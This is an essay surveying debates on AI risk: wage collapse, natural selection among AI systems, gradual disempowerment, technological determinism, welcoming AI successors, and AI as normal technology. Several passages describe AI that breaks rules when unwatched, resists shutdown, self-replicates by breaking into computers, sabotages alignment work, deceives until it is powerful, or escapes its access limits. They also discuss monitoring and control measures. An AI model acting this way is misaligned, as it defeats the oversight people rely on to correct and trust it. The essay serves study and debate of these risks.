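US farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 but only about 3 million in 1960, because tractors, trucks and cars had taken over their work. The economist Wassily Leontief warned in the early 1980s that workers might be replaced in the same way. Horses did not lose work to machines at once, which makes the comparison stronger. Railways increased the demand for horses in the nineteenth century, since goods had to be hauled to and from stations. In 1900, decades of experience would have suggested that engines create work for horses.

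In some economic models, AI makes human work more valuable before making it less valuable. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified trajectory, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical model of how firms combine people and machines, finds that AI can first make a human coordinator more valuable, because firms grow larger, and later less valuable. It also finds that in an economy divided between all-human and all-machine firms, steady progress in AI can suddenly wipe out the human firms once machine production becomes cheaper. So rising wages today would be weak evidence about wages after much more automation.

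Still, people, unlike horses, can vote and buy shares in the companies that make the machines replacing them. The number of horses fell largely because breeders stopped replacing them, whereas employers don't decide how many children people have. The number of American horses later recovered to several million because people enjoy riding them. That recovery is somewhat reassuring, but it depended entirely on the owners' affection for horses.

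Economists often answer the horse comparison with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can design 100 circuits or clean 10 rooms, while a person can design one circuit or clean one room. The AI system gives up 10 designs for every room it cleans, while the person gives up only one. If the AI system's owner employs the person to clean rooms and pays her the value of five designs for each, both of them gain.

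Comparative advantage can leave a person with work, but it does not guarantee a wage she can live on. Suppose an AI system's time costs $1 an hour and it can clean a room for 10 cents. Nobody will pay a person who takes an hour to clean the same room more than 10 cents for it. If food and shelter cost her $2 for every hour she works, she cannot survive on that wage. Horses in 1940 still had a comparative advantage in some tasks, but their work had to cover the cost of their feed. Wages would hold up better if chips or electricity stayed scarce, which would keep AI time expensive, or if customers insisted on human nurses and actors.

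*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports Matthew Barnett's estimate that there is roughly a 33% chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 67% chance within a century. The reasoning is that companies may be able to copy AI workers faster than they can build factories, so labor becomes plentiful while the equipment it needs stays scarce. This mechanism is standard economics, and it threatens people who live on wages much more than people who own factories, but the percentages depend on guesses about how fast it will happen.

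### Natural selection among AI systems

Everything described so far could happen even if AI systems obeyed people. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition would also make them less obedient. Natural selection occurs wherever individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and the differences affect how widely each one spreads. AI systems meet these conditions because companies use different models, build new ones from old ones, and copy whatever performs well. Hendrycks calls a system selfish if it behaves in ways that spread it at others' expense, whatever its intentions. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a rival tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The rival's AI has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. Systems that are harder to switch off will also tend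 to last longer.

Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, which gives the change in the average of a trait z over one generation:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Here w is the number of copies an individual leaves and w̄ is its average. The covariance measures selection, and is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The remaining term measures how the trait changes between an original and its copies. Suppose 50 of 100 AI agents break rules when nobody is watching. If each rule-breaker leaves 1.2 copies on average and each of the others leaves one, the next generation has 60 rule-breakers among 110 agents, and their share rises from 50% to 54.5%. But if developers retrain the copies so that one rule-breaker in ten stops breaking rules, only 54 remain, and the share falls to 49.1%.

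So the three conditions do not by themselves determine the direction in which a trait will evolve. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich compare the development of AI to domestication, in which people choose which animals breed and can select for docility. Engineers also borrow ideas across companies and redesign systems from scratch, whereas natural selection mostly works through small changes passed from parent to offspring. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI systems could become very dangerous, provided the systems "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

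How close AI is to evolving outside human control is disputed. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish breeding, in which people control reproduction, from open ecosystems, in which they do not. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they recommend that people keep complete, central control over AI reproduction. Boudry's Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) puts uncontrolled evolution further off than they do. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have broken into computers to do so. They admit that this is not yet evolution. To evolve in the wild, AI systems would also have to find computing power and survive people's attempts to delete them, generation after generation.

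Müller and colleagues' argument about breeding is stronger. Breeders can test only how a complex AI system behaves, and tests can miss rare failures. A company that selects AI systems for profit might therefore also select for hidden rule-breaking, even if no AI escapes human control. Whether this happens depends on how good the tests are and whether companies lose money when they are caught cheating.

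### From lost wages to lost power

The argument that people who lose their economic value would also lose political power rests partly on the example of rentier states, whose governments live on oil or other resource income and so depend less on taxpayers. In Saudi Arabia, for example, citizens have little say in how the country is run. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one afterward, which suggests that it matters whether democracy came first. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing the use of AI, similarly urges governments to pass such taxes before they lose their reasons to look after citizens.

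Other groups also have more or less political power than their economic contribution would suggest. Migrant workers do much of the labor in the Gulf states but have almost no political power. Retired people in democracies do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. These cases weaken the claim that political power depends on economic usefulness, but they don't test the whole argument. Retired people live among workers who expect to retire one day, and the soldiers and officials in all of these countries are still human. No government has yet been able to enforce its orders without human help.

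### From lost power to death

Losing political power also would not by itself kill people. Gulf monarchies give their citizens little say but provide them with public jobs, housing and health care. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI firms might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or that supplying human necessities might stop being profitable. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, from widespread use of AI through lost jobs to people who cannot afford to survive. Farming takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land, which an expanding machine economy might use for other purposes.

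A rich economy could set that land aside if anyone with power wanted it to. High prices would therefore kill everyone only if owners and rulers also lost control of their wealth, since they could otherwise buy food. Pollution or war, the other causes Critch lists, could kill rich and poor alike, so the people in charge would have a strong reason to stop them. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks humans would be unlikely to survive such a world for long. That seems plausible if no human has any power left, but much less plausible if a few still do.

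### Whether people would stop it

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers it far more likely that a few people would end up with nearly all the power than that all humans would lose it. A handful of governments and companies lead in AI, and dozens of people control them. If alignment works, these people can ask a truthful AI whether they are about to lose everything, and they are few enough to strike a deal. The paper estimates that a future in which alignment is solved but all humans lose power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

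Defenders of the paper doubt that leaders control their institutions to this extent. An AI system that serves a government's interests might not serve its president's. A leader might also accept a bargain in which she is rich and powerful for a century and her AI takes over afterward, and each such bargain would pressure her rivals to make one too. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes another way everyone could lose, in which about 20 AI companies compete to sell systems that flatter their users and pursue some worthless goals of their own. People come to believe that this is fine, and those who object use less AI and fall behind.

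That version needs AI to stay slightly misaligned for years, which may be hard to sustain. AI systems would be working on alignment in the meantime, as MacAskill hopes, and might remove the remaining flaws. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be the more familiar one, AI that seeks power. A slow process also gives people time to learn what is going wrong, though it gets harder for them to act if they are losing influence at the same time.

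Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that people would resist long before they were displaced. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it, so in their account society slides toward disaster without serious opposition. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumor can bring down a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could start a political upheaval before the AI arrives. This makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because frightened governments might restrict AI or race to arm themselves with it.

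Kulveit and colleagues discuss ways to resist, including taxes on AI revenue, mandatory human oversight and limits on AI ownership. They expect these measures to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value people give up by following a rule, the more they gain by evading it. Even a stopgap would help if it preserved people's ability to take back what they had delegated. For example, a city that lets AI run its power grid can take back control while it still employs engineers who can operate the grid.

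## The view that full automation will come whatever anyone chooses

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) apply technological determinism to AI in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that people discover technologies in a roughly fixed order that no society controls, and that AI able to replace workers will outcompete AI that only assists them. They conclude that machines will end up doing nearly every job, whatever anyone decides, and they think this would be good. The three run Mechanize, a company that works to automate labor, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to join it.

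Kulveit and colleagues also expect competition to push people out of work, but they think people can still prevent this. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, and think barriers can only delay full automation. In the terms used earlier, they see full automation as unconditionally inevitable.

### Inventions made twice

Inventors working separately have often reached the same result at nearly the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that still produces the world's aluminum. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. Barnett and colleagues take such cases as evidence that inventions follow quickly once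 their prerequisites exist. They estimate that the computing power needed to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained the model.

They also quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought that discoveries made only once were the exceptions that needed explaining. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes a version of this hypothesis in which more than one person could have made any discovery independently, even if only one person ever did. That is hard to test, because once someone publishes a discovery, other people have little reason to make it again.

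Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. A government can hardly make people forget what they know, but it can use money and laws to change how many of them work on a problem.

Lists of double discoveries also leave out the discoveries nobody made. Suppose 1,000 researchers each pick one of 1,000 possible discoveries at random, and all succeed. On average, 264 of the discoveries will have two or more discoverers, 368 will have one, and 368 will have none. So about 42% of the discoveries made will have more than one discoverer, even though more than a third of the possible discoveries remain unmade.

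In this example the number of discoverers roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the pattern to expect when many people each have a small, independent chance of making each discovery. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) tested whether real breakthroughs fit this pattern. They took 12,564 highly cited papers that had largely displaced earlier work, meaning that later researchers tended to cite the new paper without the old one. They then grouped those that had displaced the same work. For example, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing both reworked Kurt Gödel's theorems about the limits of mathematical proof. A few groups were much larger than a Poisson distribution would produce. Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions, though funding and collaboration affect how and when they happen.

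Their evidence doesn't quite establish this. Two papers can displace the same work without making the same discovery. They also pair James Watson and Francis Crick's model of DNA with a paper by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, but Watson and Crick had used Franklin's data, so the two teams were not independent.

A better way to find out how common multiples are is to count all discoveries, including the obscure ones. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews several attempts. In a 1966 survey of scientists, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on, which suggests a rate of about 2.5% over a whole project. In structural biology, where a shared database records almost every finished protein structure, more than one team had worked on 2.9% of them. If someone else has a chance p of making a given discovery each year, the chance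 that nobody has made it after t years is:

P(still unmade) = (1 − p)^t

If p is 2.5%, a discovery abandoned by its first discoverer has a 60% chance of still not being made after 20 years and an 8% chance after a century. If p is 10%, the chance after 20 years is 12%. Clancy suspects that p is closer to 10% for important ideas, at least when people can recognize their importance in advance. The most popular group of proteins in the database drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. He concludes that the main course of science and technology is robust but its finer details are not.

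People can clearly see the importance of AI that can replace workers, and many companies are pursuing it. The evidence on multiple discovery is therefore good reason to think that no single inventor or company is essential. It is much weaker evidence that nobody can slow the work down, because the chance of a discovery depends on how many people are free to try.

### The Aztecs and the Spanish

Hall and Héroult had learned much the same chemistry, so their having the same idea is not very surprising. Societies with no contact are a better test of whether technology follows one path. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, Aztec and Spanish societies had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues point out that both nevertheless had irrigation, street grids, currency, cotton cloth, monumental stone buildings, tax officials, and a monarch above a hereditary nobility.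 They infer that there is often only one efficient solution to a problem.

Their list includes the concept of zero, which the Spanish didn't invent independently but got from the Arab world, which had got it from India. But people in India and Mesoamerica arrived at zero separately, so the general point still holds.

The wheel is a weaker example for Barnett and colleagues, who list it among the inventions that distant civilizations developed independently. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to their essay, Luke Drago points out that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, even though they had good roads, including a Maya causeway more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no large animals to pull carts. Drago answers that they could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry goods on their backs, not to pull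 carts.

A determinist could reply that Mesoamericans did discover the wheel, as the theory predicts, and used it only on toys because carts were not worth building there. But the theory then predicts less, since two societies can know the same principle and build very different technology from it. In 1519 the Spanish had ocean-going ships, steel and guns, and the Aztecs did not. This lag was short compared with 10,000 years, but it also mattered, because it helped decide which state survived.

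More recent separations were shorter and less complete. Clancy describes how scientists on opposite sides of the First World War largely stopped citing each other's new work, and their topics drifted further apart each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed areas that Americans hardly worked on. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years before he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on similar problems. Yet both countries built computers, jet aircraft and space rockets. This fits the picture of a robust trunk with variable branches. Determinists and their critics disagree about whether full automation belongs to the trunk.

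### What would count against determinism

Drago argues that no evidence could refute the theory, because a determinist can always say that a civilization lacking some technology needed more time. Barnett and colleagues begin with a claim about technology in general but later narrow it, saying that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. They set human cloning aside because its benefits would take decades to arrive. Drago objects that they could say something similar about anything people decline to build.

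The theory would be testable if its defenders said which technologies offer such advantages before knowing whether anyone built them. If one of these was feasible, had no good substitute, and still went unbuilt for generations, that would count against determinism. So would evidence that isolated societies with similar means developed their technologies in very different orders.

Evidence that people had deliberately changed which technology came first would also count against a fixed order. Drago's main example is renewable energy. Governments subsidized it while it was still uneconomic, and as production grew it became cheap enough to compete with fossil fuels. He also cites AI itself. OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors did not expect a return, and Google published the design behind today's language models when it might have earned more by keeping it secret. These cases are good evidence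 that people can change the order and timing of technologies. They are weaker evidence against the claim that full automation will eventually come, because later engineers might have reached the same technologies without the subsidies or the donors.

Other critics object that a few people and moments have far more influence on history than the rest. A Soviet officer's judgment in 1983 may have prevented a nuclear war, which would have stopped most work on automation. So full automation is inevitable only if civilization survives long enough to build it. But the example does not show that a surviving civilization would have chosen different technologies.

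The essay's critics have also questioned its assumption that humanity will stay as badly coordinated as it is now. If people got better at acting together, perhaps with help from AI, they could decide which technologies to develop. If this is possible, the future of AI was not already settled in October 2025, though people would have to coordinate better before full automation arrived, and there may be too little time.

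### How views of past technology shape forecasts

Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements about whether AI will transform society are often disagreements about history. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, thinks that each technology grows along an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, but that when one levels off a new one takes over, so progress as a whole is exponential. Theodore Modis, who has fitted S-curves to many trends, thinks progress as a whole will also level off.

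Early data can hardly settle whether growth will stay exponential or level off in an S-curve. When a standard S-curve reaches 10% of its ceiling, it is only 10% below the exponential curve it resembled at the start. Both sides have also made bad forecasts. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal output, predicted that technological progress would become practically vertical by 2025. Modis expected internet use to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has reached about 92%.

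Fisher and Severini argue that anyone who calls a transformation by AI certain must also be certain that machines can be intelligent, that long-run history is a reliable guide, and that progress will stay exponential. Barnett and colleagues don't need exponential progress, because steady progress would also lead to full automation eventually. The performance of current AI systems has also made it much less doubtful that machines can be intelligent. Their case therefore depends mainly on history, and what people conclude from history depends a lot on which examples they think of first, since the telephone supports convergence while solar panels support a role for human choice.

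### Why replacement would beat assistance

Barnett and colleagues compare giving a human cleaner better tools with building a robot that cleans rooms without a human. The tools can achieve only so much because the cleaner has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once.

A standard formula from computing, Amdahl's law, makes this exact. If a person has to do a share h of the job and a machine does the rest s times faster than she would, the whole job speeds up by a factor of:

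1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose the cleaner has to do a tenth of the work herself. If her tools do the rest nine times faster, she cleans five times as many rooms as before and spends half her time on the part the tools can't do. Even with infinitely fast tools, she could clean only ten times as many rooms as she did originally. So the better the tools get, the larger her share of the remaining cost, and the more her employer saves by replacing her.

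This argument is convincing for work in which the human part is only a cost, but it does not apply where customers want a human or the law requires one. Drago thinks tools that assist people could stay competitive more widely, because developers would learn from many individual customers and cut prices as they sold more. He has a commercial interest in such tools, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which develops AI for individual users. He admits that this market would shrink if people lost their incomes first, and that he can't guarantee the plan would work. It seems reasonable to expect such tools to do well for some years, but customer feedback would not remove the ceiling in the formula.

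### Hurrying the inevitable

If full automation is inevitable, it may seem odd to recruit people to bring it about. Drago compares Mechanize to Karl Marx, who regarded revolution as a law of history but wrote a pamphlet to encourage one. Drago suspects that the claim of inevitability is a recruiting tool, because AI depends on a small number of talented people who could work on something else.

A person can consistently believe that full automation is inevitable and try to bring it about sooner. Barnett and colleagues say the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to do it. They want to hasten it because they expect great wealth, much longer lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. But this means people can influence when automation arrives, and the timing may affect how things turn out.

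Keller, who is also a technological determinist, makes this objection in *Water Above the Ocean*. Britain was bound to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while the partition of India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Faster automation would similarly leave people less time to prepare. Keller does not want to stop American AI progress, because delay also leads to deaths, for example by keeping safer self-driving cars off the roads.

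The case for haste depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of human extinction. About 60 million people die each year, out of a population of about 8 billion. Suppose that delaying AI by a year would lead to all 60 million of those deaths, which is surely too high, since even very good medicine would not save everyone at once. The delay would still save more lives on average than it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. So someone who wants to hurry has to argue that a year of extra preparation would reduce the risk by less than that, and the inevitability of automation does not support this argument.

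### From full automation to the end of humanity

Determinists who agree that automation is coming can still expect very different lives for people afterward. Machines could do every job while people lived on taxes, investments or gifts and went on voting. An AI would not have to be superintelligent, or even much better than the best humans, to replace a worker. In another essay, quoted by Drago, Mechanize expects the wealth to be widely shared because governments already redistribute a great deal of income against the wishes of the rich. Barnett has also written that people might lose their wealth to expropriation or violent revolution. Keller is more worried and, like Kulveit and colleagues, points to states that get their income from natural resources.

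The argument from full automation to disempowerment also requires that people lose their property and political rights and never get them back. If these went to a small group of humans, most people would be powerless, but humanity as a whole would not be. The argument for extinction must add that whoever held power would kill people or take what they need to live, and that no group of people anywhere would survive. Yudkowsky and Soares defend such premises with claims about the goals and abilities of AI systems, and Kulveit and colleagues with claims about competition, but the history of the telephone supports neither set of claims.

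### Those who welcome AI successors

Some people expect AI to take humanity's place and don't regard this as a catastrophe. Barnett objects to AI systems seizing power by force, but he thinks it would probably be good, or at least neutral, if people handed over power through law and trade. The roboticist Hans Moravec went further in books published in 1988 and 1999. He expected intelligent machines, which he called "mind children", to outcompete humans. He thought people should give these machines every advantage, as parents do for children they hope will surpass them, and bow out once humans had nothing left to contribute.

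Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, supports the fastest possible technological progress. Some of its founders argue from physics that matter tends to organize itself in ways that capture and use more energy, that life and markets are examples, and that AI will continue the process, possibly without biological humans. Many supporters simply want less regulation and expect people to benefit. The physics argument is a poor reason to welcome AI successors, because a tendency in nature can be bad. People are right to put out wildfires, for example, even though fires also use up energy quickly.

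Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), gave a fuller argument in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that succession to AI or to augmented humans is inevitable for four reasons: no government or shared point of view controls the whole world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab, which is trying to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

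The first and last steps are the most doubtful. Preventing succession might require only an agreement among the few countries able to build advanced AI, rather than a world government. And intelligence does not always bring power. The most intelligent people rarely run countries, though a much larger gap in ability might matter more. The conclusion also covers augmented humans, who might simply be humanity's descendants.

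Sutton gives several reasons to welcome succession by AI. People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and he thinks building intelligence would be a triumph of that effort. It would also begin a new stage in the history of the universe, in which intelligent beings design their successors instead of just reproducing. He thinks that humanity's record is poor, that most people have little influence over world affairs, and that demanding the future always suit the species that came first is a kind of entitlement. He also says people can choose whether to regard AI systems as their offspring.

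Patel accepts all four steps of the argument but not this attitude. He points out that the Nazis were human, and that nobody would hand power to a new generation of Nazis just because they were family. He would also want to know what kind of change he was being asked to support, as a Russian unhappy with the tsar should have before supporting the Bolsheviks. The main objection to welcoming AI successors is that greater intelligence doesn't guarantee they would be kind, happy, or even conscious. Minsky's imaginary machine that turns the planet into computers to prove one theorem would also be a successor. Patel suggests giving AI systems good values, as parents try to do with children, but Sutton doubts that there are universal values everyone could agree on. Sutton wants the change to be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that it is inevitable, because people who refused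 would be displaced anyway.

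## The view that AI is a technology people can keep under control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy, but they call it "normal" because they think the change will take decades and people can deal with its dangers by ordinary means such as inspections, liability law and computer security. In their view, staying in control requires neither drastic policies nor a technical breakthrough.

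Unlike Barnett and colleagues, they reject technological determinism. They expect AI to keep getting more capable indefinitely but deny that this must lead to a loss of control, so their dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares is mainly about P(catastrophe if built). They call this the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They also decline to guess what would come after the advanced AI they describe, which they think would be as futile as planning for computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

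### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. On this view, an AI system's power matters much more than its intelligence.

Humanity would then lose control of AI only if capable systems gained great power and used it against people. Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep AI systems from gaining that power, whereas those who fear superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can, so they put their hopes in alignment. For example, an AI system that can read a company's accounts but cannot move its money has little power over the company, however capable it is. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege, under which each person or program gets only the access its task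 requires. Companies can also audit systems before release, monitor them in use, install circuit breakers that stop them at a set limit, and use simpler, more reliable AI systems to check the more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because reviewers would soon approve everything without looking, or their employer would lose business to a less careful rival.

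The distinction exposes a gap in any argument that AI will be in charge because it is more intelligent than people. But capability can also be a way to get power. A system that is good at finding flaws in software might find one in the software that limits its access. People also give power to systems that do their jobs well, which worries Kulveit and colleagues. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. That should keep companies from using AI that fails every week, but it gives them less reason to avoid AI that fails once in ten years and does enormous damage.

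### Comparing AI with people who use AI

Forecasts of superintelligence usually compare AI with unaided people, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it should be compared with people who have AI tools. They think AI is not more intelligent than such people in any useful sense. They admit that chess is an exception, since a grandmaster working with a chess program can hardly do better than play the program's moves. But they think chess is unusual because it rewards fast calculation. In the few real jobs that need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast parts and people stay in charge of the overall system.

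This comparison is partly true by definition, because it counts every improvement in AI as an improvement in the people who use it. It is reassuring only if the AI serves their interests. Suppose a company's directors take all their advice from one AI system. Together they are as capable as the system, but they may have no way to find out if it misleads them. They could consult a second system, but then their safety would depend on that system's honesty. So alignment still matters, even if people have excellent tools.

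### Why they expect slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor think that inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them each have their own speed limits. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors didn't see large gains until they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Similarly, 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

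Change is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One clue it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because the mistakes a car makes while learning can kill people.

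Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, sum up the argument as the claim that AI does its good and its harm when people deploy it, not when developers build it. Many of the limits on AI lie outside the technology, so a system could not remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think this makes AI's effects easy to predict. Few observers foresaw "AI psychosis", in which a flattering chatbot reinforces a user's delusions. Many had expected AI to manipulate elections, but that had not happened.

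### Races to cut safety

Competing companies may all neglect safety because careful firms lose customers to careless ones. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this is an old problem with a known solution. American steamboat owners, meatpackers, mine owners, clothing manufacturers and airlines all once competed this way. They could leave passengers, workers or customers to bear the harm from accidents, and customers could not easily tell a safe product from a dangerous one. Once governments imposed inspections, standards and liability, carelessness cost the companies money and they stopped competing this way.

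Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously and became the leader. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its license after safety failures, and fell behind. Uber's self-driving unit was notorious for lax safety, and the company had to sell it. Social media is their counterexample. When a car crashes, people can usually tell who is to blame, but researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media.

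The historical cases are good evidence that competition doesn't make safety impossible, but regulation mostly came after people had died. Exploding boilers had killed more than 2,000 people on American steamboats before Congress passed an effective law in 1852. New York tightened its factory laws after 146 garment workers died in the Triangle fire of 1911. These accidents left nearly everyone alive to learn from them. The cases therefore support Narayanan and Kapoor if AI disasters start small, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

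Narayanan and Kapoor see less reason to expect a race between countries, since a country that adopts unsafe AI mostly harms itself. They compare this to nuclear power, since countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not unsafe power stations. They exclude military AI because it involves secret capabilities and different pressures. That is a fair limit for an essay, but it leaves out the setting in which governments have most often accepted great danger to keep up with a rival.

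### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want societies to be resilient, meaning able to limit the damage from AI whatever its source, rather than to rely on one decisive fix. For example, a criminal might use AI to write emails that trick employees into giving up their passwords. Training the AI model to refuse won't solve the problem, because it can't distinguish a persuasive email meant for fraud from one meant for marketing. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work no matter who wrote the message. Companies that make synthetic DNA can also screen orders for dangerous sequences, which would hinder both a terrorist and a misaligned AI.

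Some of these policies would be risky if superintelligence were close. Narayanan and Kapoor favor releasing models openly because this spreads defensive tools and prevents a few companies from controlling AI, but they admit that it might make a superintelligence harder to contain. Most of their other proposals, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help whether or not superintelligence is close.

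In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse. Someone can use AI to attack a hospital before the hospital has retrained its staff to benefit from it. Safety then depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. Automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and defenders benefited more than attackers because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan still expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI. Ordinary measures can hardly prevent disasters without funding, and the two describe the US government's work on resilience so far as underwhelming.

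### Misalignment as a speculative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay calls catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks it discusses. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone gave such a system control over something important. But a system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, since researchers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to catch it. As with Bensinger's general, a record of good behavior would not be enough to establish trust, so keeping such a system under control would depend heavily on how well these methods work.

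They call a risk "speculative" if it may actually be zero and research could show this. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and better measurements soon ruled out an impact. The risk of nuclear war is different, because it depends on events that nobody can measure in advance.

A risk can be speculative and still be large enough to act on. If someone thinks the true chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be zero or 20%, she should act as if it were 10% until she learns more. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such numbers have no basis, because there are no similar past events from which to estimate them, but that is just as much a problem for someone who is confident the risk is tiny. Waiting for evidence is also riskier with AI than with an asteroid, because measuring an asteroid doesn't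 bring it closer, while the surest way to learn how a more advanced AI behaves is to build it.

### Two predictions about human limits

The essay predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting political events such as elections. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest. Narayanan and Kapoor think people are already close to the limit in both, because so much of what happens is chance. The standard way to score forecasts shows what such a limit would look like. If an event has a true chance p and a forecaster says f, her average squared error, known as the Brier score, is:

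average error = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

A lower Brier score is better. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster still averages 0.21, and one who says 60% averages 0.22. No forecaster can average below 0.21, so a superhuman one would have little room to do better than the one who says 60%.

When the essay came out, the best human forecasters were clearly ahead of AI. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need another 10 to 15 years to match them, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Cowen was right. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding records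 in forecasting tournaments. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares new AI systems with forecasts people made in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute concedes the point and planned a new human round for fall 2026. Live contests avoid this problem. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The bots trailed by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026, and by 0.26 in summer 2026, a gap too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. Hindustan Times' *Artificial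 intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest, for the first time that summer.

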